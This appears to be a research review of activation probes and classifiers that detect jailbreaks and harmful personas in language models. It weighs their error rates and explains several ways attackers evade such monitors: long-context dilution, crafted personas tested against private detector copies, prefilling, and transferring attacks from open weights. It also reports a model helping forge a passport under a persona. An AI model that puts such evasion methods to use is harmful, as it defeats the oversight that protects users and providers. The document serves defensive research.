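Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They judge only the user's input. To make long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or between large bodies of code. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens.

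An averaged linear probe scores each token and takes the mean. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5, and all other tokens score −1. In a 400-token prompt, the mean is 2, and the probe flags it. In a million-token prompt with the same request, the mean is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code.

The redesigned probe learns a value and a weight for each token. It computes the weighted average of the values within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

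score = maximum over windows of (Σ weight × value) / (Σ weight)

In the example, a window inside the harmful request averages 5 regardless of the prompt's length. The table shows error rates for this probe, three other probes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier. The "narrative" attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Narrative attacks missed |
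|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The paper attributes the attention probe's trouble with long inputs to false alarms, but in these results the probe raised none and missed most of the attacks. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. One probe that relied on the single highest-scoring token missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs.

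A detector can miss a persona in the same way. An attacker can set up a character in the first message, chat harmlessly for hours, and then ask for something dangerous. If the detector averages its readings over the whole conversation, the opening hardly affects the result. Averaging can also hide a gradual shift, like the one Lu and colleagues saw in Llama with a distressed user, because the early, normal replies dilute the later ones.

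Keeping the score from the most extreme window would handle both cases. But it would probably cause more false alarms in a persona detector than in a hacking detector, because ordinary conversation shifts the persona score more often than harmless code resembles an attack.

The last column of the table is the closest the paper comes to testing persona detection. The redesigned probe missed 42.5% of narrative attacks, five times its rate on plain short ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed half as many. A variant of the redesigned probe that used the highest-scoring token at test time missed 23.0%, so activations may carry enough information to do better. The redesigned probe also missed 26.3% of conversations that began innocently and escalated, compared with 13.5% for Flash. Flash flagged more of the harmless conversations on similar topics (19.7% against 11.5%), though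 judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only 61 conversations.

Google DeepMind also tried a cascade with two thresholds. It clears inputs that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this probe can flag an input on its own. With about 8% of inputs sent to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. These results come from tests rather than live Gemini traffic, but the company says they informed the probes it now uses there.

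### Classifiers that pause the answer at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers trained separately for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. As in TrajGuard, a suspicious reading pauses the answer while a second check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

Other activation classifiers identify the subject of a conversation and send anything about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a reasoning model, which decides whether to block it. The subject doesn't depend on the character the model is playing, so these classifiers might still work well under a persona jailbreak, though *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives developers reason to test them on a model that is in character.

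On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system, including its text-based parts, caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI does not give a corresponding false-positive rate. The UK AI Security Institute, which had live feedback on the classifiers' decisions, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing.

### Is anyone monitoring personas in deployment?

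No company appears to have said publicly that it monitors persona directions in a deployed product. Anthropic proposes monitoring them in its post on persona vectors, saying this "could allow" developers or users to step in when a model drifts towards a dangerous trait. The 2026 system cards describe safeguards by subject. Anthropic defines the extra protections on Claude Fable 5 by high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 cover similar domains. OpenAI applies the GPT-5.6 Sol safeguards to the newer GPT-6 Sol, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

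According to the Astra card, OpenAI checks all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, using a system modelled on an internal one that covers the model's full record of actions and written reasoning. This monitoring has a similar purpose to a persona detector, but OpenAI doesn't describe it as reading activations.

Companies may monitor more than they disclose. OpenAI says its public account leaves out details that could help attackers, and those details might include a persona detector.

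False alarms would be one reason not to deploy a persona detector yet. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that made Fable 5 hand about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model. Users had been losing access to Fable 5 over everyday health questions. The line between harmless and harmful characters is probably harder to draw than the line around dangerous biology.

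### Combining a persona signal with a content signal

Rules that require several signals at once could limit those alarms. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) build such rules in *GAVEL* from 23 "cognitive elements", which can be topics, tasks or instructions to the user. A few resemble character traits, such as flattering the user or posing as a human. To learn each element, they recorded a model's activations while it revised short texts and thought about that element. A small neural network then estimates, token by token, which elements are present.

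The rules combine elements with "and" and "or". The rule for romance scams requires emotional engagement, either trust-building or posing as a human, and either a mention of payment or an instruction such as to buy, click or send something. A companion who is only affectionate doesn't trigger it. The rule for feeding a user's delusions requires conspiratorial talk and at least one of flattery, emotional engagement or posing as a human. An element counts if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, so one from the first turn can still help trigger a rule in the fifteenth.

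On conversations with Mistral 7B, GAVEL's rules had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations not flagged) of 1.00 for romance scams and 0.95 for delusions, compared with 0.94 and 0.86 for Llama Guard 4. A GPT-4 judge with instructions for each category matched GAVEL on plain conversations. When the researchers mixed harmless chatter into the harmful material, the judge's detection rate for delusions fell to 12%, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category.

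GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which probably made the test easier. The rules flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. Both rates are far above the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's system refuses.

A developer could add a persona direction to such a rule as another element. But a rule that requires both persona and content fails when the content signal is weak, as with the tax evader's advice on overheads. In an invented example, each detector has a threshold of 0, and the tax evader scores 4 for persona and −1 for content. The rule misses him, but a simple average of the two scores, which is a weighted sum like Anthropic's, is 1.5 and raises an alarm. A villain's monologue with scores of 4 and −5 averages −0.5 and raises no alarm. Nobody appears to have published a test of either combination on persona jailbreaks.

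## Adversarial tests: can a crafted persona avoid detection?

An attacker who has the model's weights could probably write a persona that a persona detector misses, because they could make the same measurements as the detector and discard every persona it would flag. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Tehabsim and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded activation monitors by optimising against them, and a few papers that propose defences have tested them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Those defences detect harmful requests and answers, so the results apply to personas only by analogy.

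### What the attacker knows

Most published detection rates come from attacks written without knowledge of the detector. Such attacks can still evade detection by chance. Doda's last-token probes missed many requests wrapped in templates that were not written to fool a probe.

An attacker who sees the detector's yes-or-no output can keep the personas that pass and discard the rest. An attacker with the weights can compute the activations privately, build a copy of the detector and test personas against it without the provider seeing the failed attempts.

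| What the attacker has | Who can be in this position |
|---|---|
| No information about the detector | Any user of a hosted model |
| The detector's yes-or-no answers | A user of a hosted model that visibly blocks or cuts off flagged answers |
| The model's weights | Anyone, if the developer has released them; otherwise the developer's staff or a thief |

A user of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 is therefore in one of the first two positions, depending on what the provider does with an alarm. Blocking the answer prevents the harm, but the attacker learns that the attempt failed. If the provider instead flags the answer silently for later review, the attacker doesn't learn about the alarm but still gets the answer.

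Many services host open models, so their users can download the same weights. They would still lack the detector's threshold, and perhaps the exact version of the model that the service runs. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker of this kind, who knows how the monitor works but can't query it.

Keeping a model's weights closed may protect its persona detector less than it seems to. Lu and colleagues compared how characters are arranged along the main persona component in models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and every pair of models had a correlation above 0.92. A character that looks like the assistant in an open model may well do so in a closed one, so an attacker could practise on the open model. This is a guess, because they had no closed models to compare.

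### The condition for evasion

A crafted persona evades the detector only if the model gives harmful help while the probe's reading stays on the harmless side of the threshold. A persona that keeps the reading on that side but gets a refusal has failed.

A detector with one direction constrains the model's activations along only one of thousands of dimensions, so a harmful character could in principle get the same reading as the default assistant, much as the angel and the demon matched each other. Whether a real prompt can produce such a state depends on how closely the model's compliance is tied to the reading. The evidence suggests they are partly related, which would make evasion possible but not effortless.

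Personas that evade detection seem less likely to elicit harmful answers. In Lu and colleagues' two-turn test, openings near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to them. This may be because a model playing a character close to its default often keeps its identity. Models given roles such as lawyer or debugger usually took on the job but still described themselves as language models. A model that regards itself as the assistant probably still refuses most of what the assistant would refuse.

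A persona that avoids detection may still get harmful help, though. Some persona jailbreaks still worked under Lu and colleagues' activation capping, so a model can give harmful help while its reading at the capped layers is normal. A user can't edit activations, so this doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same result. The information broker is closer to a real case, since Qwen helped with a fake passport in half of the runs immediately after a reply with a normal reading.

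Lu and colleagues also picked their 275 roles for variety, while an attacker would look for personas that evade detection. Suppose one persona in 200 gives harmful help while the detector's reading stays normal. A set of 275 roles would contain one or two such personas, and the averages would still look reassuring. An attacker needs only one, and would find about five by trying 1,000 personas against a private copy of the detector.

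A crafted persona might avoid an "evil" trait vector more easily than the Assistant Axis. Su and colleagues found that the vector's reading rises with how evil the answer sounds, but usable criminal advice doesn't have to sound evil. Chowdhury and colleagues used roles as mild as an analyst, and many of the jailbreaks worked.

### Why a check at the end of the prompt can fail

A check at the last prompt token covers only what the model has computed before it starts to answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap for prefilling attacks, in which the user supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Some services allow prefilling for legitimate reasons. By the end of such a prompt, the model seems to have agreed already, so its activations may look like those of a model helping with something harmless.

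Mitra's remedy was response-time probing, in which a linear probe checks the activations of the first few tokens the model writes and halts the answer if they look harmful. In a June 2026 paper, Mitra reported an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, and said the probe stopped prefilling attacks that Llama Guard 3 missed entirely. When Mitra selected attack variants to evade the probe, it reportedly caught 65% of them on Llama 3.1 8B, with 30% still succeeding, and caught almost none on Mistral 7B.

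In November 2026 Mitra wrote in a note added to the paper that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including the finding that prompt-time defences miss prefilling attacks. The paper's results, including the adaptive ones, are therefore not evidence for or against response-time probing.

Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. Any defence that compares activations at a single layer with a harmless reference, and acts only when they differ, will miss every attack whose activations fall inside the reference. This holds whether the defence checks once at the end of the prompt or at every token of the answer. The argument restates the condition for evasion and is true almost by definition. It doesn't show that anyone can write such an attack, or that the attack would still get useful help from the model.

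Checking later should therefore help only to the extent that activations are harder to disguise once the model is writing something harmful. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that they are, since activations drifted towards the malicious region as jailbroken models wrote their answers. But the twelve attacks in that test were published ones that targeted the model, not TrajGuard.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that timing also matters within the answer. At a random 20% of token-generation steps, a safety-tuned copy of the model scores the text so far, and generation stops if the score crosses a threshold. Scoring during generation worked substantially better than scoring only the finished answer, and it worked best at the moment when the harmful content appeared.

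The response is also where a persona detector can observe the character. But a persona crafted to sound like the default assistant would try to keep the detector's reading normal throughout the response, and neither experiment tested such a persona.

### More directions and more layers

Evading detection is harder when an attacker must keep several readings normal at once. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, the paper that introduced MTK, tested this with an attacker who had full access to the model and the detector. Its comparison included HiddenDetect, which measures how closely activations at the last prompt token match a fixed refusal direction. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless instructions.

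The attacker jailbroke Llama 2 in 81% of attempts against HiddenDetect, and did so undetected in 78%. On Vicuna, both rates were 90%. The detector therefore caught about 4% of the successful attacks on Llama 2 and almost none on Vicuna. MTK, which follows a prompt through the model's layers, caught 85% of the attacks adapted to it on Vicuna.

That 85% is probably too optimistic for a live service because it depends on a threshold set on curated instructions, which causes too many false alarms on real users' messages. With a threshold set on real messages, MTK caught an average of 55% of published attacks on Vicuna, even though nobody had adapted those attacks to evade it. MTK's score also depends on rankings, which change in jumps, so attack methods that work by small improvements get little guidance from it. Other kinds of attack might do better. The attacks were strings added to a request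 rather than personas.

A persona detector could monitor several persona components in the same way. Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to cover 70% of the variation among their role vectors. The default assistant is almost at one end of the range on the first component but well inside it on the next nine. On those nine, a persona could depart from the default in either direction, and many harmless characters would too.

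Adding directions also increases false alarms. If ten directions each flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and their mistakes were unrelated, the detector would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of those conversations. Bringing the total back to 1% means raising each direction's threshold, which removes some of the protection that the extra directions added.

### Secrecy

Aremu and colleagues try to keep the attacker from getting a copy of the detector. They fine-tune the model so that its activations line up with a random direction whenever it writes something harmful, and they call this an activation watermark. The provider can then detect harmful output with a single similarity calculation. Attackers can learn how the method works without learning the direction, which only the provider knows.

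They compared the watermark with an ordinary activation probe and two text classifiers on Qwen2.5 7B, with every detector set to flag 1% of harmless responses. The adapted attacker practised on a stand-in detector: a probe they had trained themselves, a related text classifier, or a watermark with a different secret direction. The table shows the share of harmful answers each detector missed.

| Detector | Nested fiction (DeepInception), not adapted | Automated attack, not adapted | Automated attack, adapted |
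|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 77% | 88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | 86% | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 67% | 68% | 37% |

Adapting the attack helped only against the ordinary probe. That probe missed fewer of the automated attacks than either text classifier when the attacks were not adapted, but more when they were. Aremu and colleagues argue that this is because anyone who retrains a probe finds nearly the same direction, so practicing against a copy also helps against the original.

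The 37% figure makes the watermark look better than it is, because an attacker who knows about the watermark can send the unadapted attack, which got past it 68% of the time. A fairer comparison uses the attacker's best result against each detector, which is 68% for the watermark and 93% for the probe. The watermark is still an improvement, and it lowered the model's score on a coding benchmark by about two percentage points. The attackers couldn't see the detector's answers, so the test doesn't show how well the watermark would work in a service that visibly blocks.

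Of the attacks in the table, nested fiction is the closest to a persona jailbreak, and it evaded the ordinary probe 86% of the time without any adaptation.

Persona directions are particularly hard to keep secret because they are already in the model and the methods for finding them are public. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the English Assistant Axis almost exactly from a small sample of the roles and questions. A provider that hosts an open model could hide its probe's layer and threshold but not its direction.

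A developer could instead train the model to use a secret direction that marks harmful characters. Aremu and colleagues assigned a separate direction to each of 20 invented people and could correctly identify whose secret a response had disclosed 80% of the time, so one model can carry many such marks. Nobody seems to have tried this with personas.

### Pairing with a text classifier, and retraining

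A persona that evades an activation detector still has to produce harmful text, which a second detector can check. Anthropic's production system pairs detectors in this way, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute the benefit of pairing to the two detectors making different mistakes.

However, pairing two weak detectors still leaves a weak defense. The adapted attacks in Aremu and colleagues' test got past the probe 93% of the time and past Qwen3Guard 79% of the time. If one attack could do as well against both, and the two detectors' misses were independent, it would escape both 0.93 × 0.79 = 73% of the time. A single attack aimed at both would probably do somewhat worse, since it has more conditions to meet. A text classifier that judges the reply should work better than one that judges the prompt, because an attacker can make a prompt look harmless more easily than a set of working instructions.

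Providers usually retrain a detector after discovering an attack that got past it. This requires finding the attack, and an attacker who practises privately shows the provider only the finished version. Retraining can also make the detector worse on other inputs, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one attack family to MTK's references.

Rerunning the same procedure for finding a persona direction achieves almost nothing, because it gives almost the same direction, as Yoo and colleagues' repeat runs in English showed. The developer would have to add new characters, such as calm professionals who help with crimes, and check how many ordinary consultants the new direction flags.

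### What a test on personas would have to measure

The developer would first choose the detector and set its threshold, using harmless traffic that includes role-play and fiction. Red-teamers would then write personas with no information, with access to the detector's outputs, and with access to the weights. They would need to publish only the outcomes, not the prompts.

The main outcome is the share of all attempts that get usable harmful help without triggering an alarm. This can be very different from the share of harmful answers that escape detection. In one of Aremu and colleagues' tests, the attacker kept only candidates that had worked against four practice watermarks, which left 16 out of 1,000. Six of those 16 then got past a fifth watermark, so the evasion rate was 37.5% among the candidates kept but 0.6% among all candidates.

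The test should also measure how much harder the detector makes the attack. If personas written without trying to avoid detection succeed 80% of the time, and those that must also avoid it succeed 20% of the time, the detector has removed three-quarters of the successes, though a determined attacker can still get through. Judges would have to score how useful the answers are, because a persona kept close to the model's default may comply but give vaguer answers. Counting the alarms before the first undetected success would show whether a provider could have caught the attacker earlier.

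The red-teamers should be free to choose the language. An English detector, for example, would register a shift exactly along the Swahili axis at only 38% of its true size. They should also be allowed several turns, with an alarm at any turn counting as detection.

The same attacks should also be tested against a good text classifier that reads the whole conversation, and the attackers should know about both detectors. Otherwise the test can't show whether the persona probe catches anything the classifier misses. The test would also need many attempts. If none of 40 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 9%, and it takes about 300 failed attacks in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.
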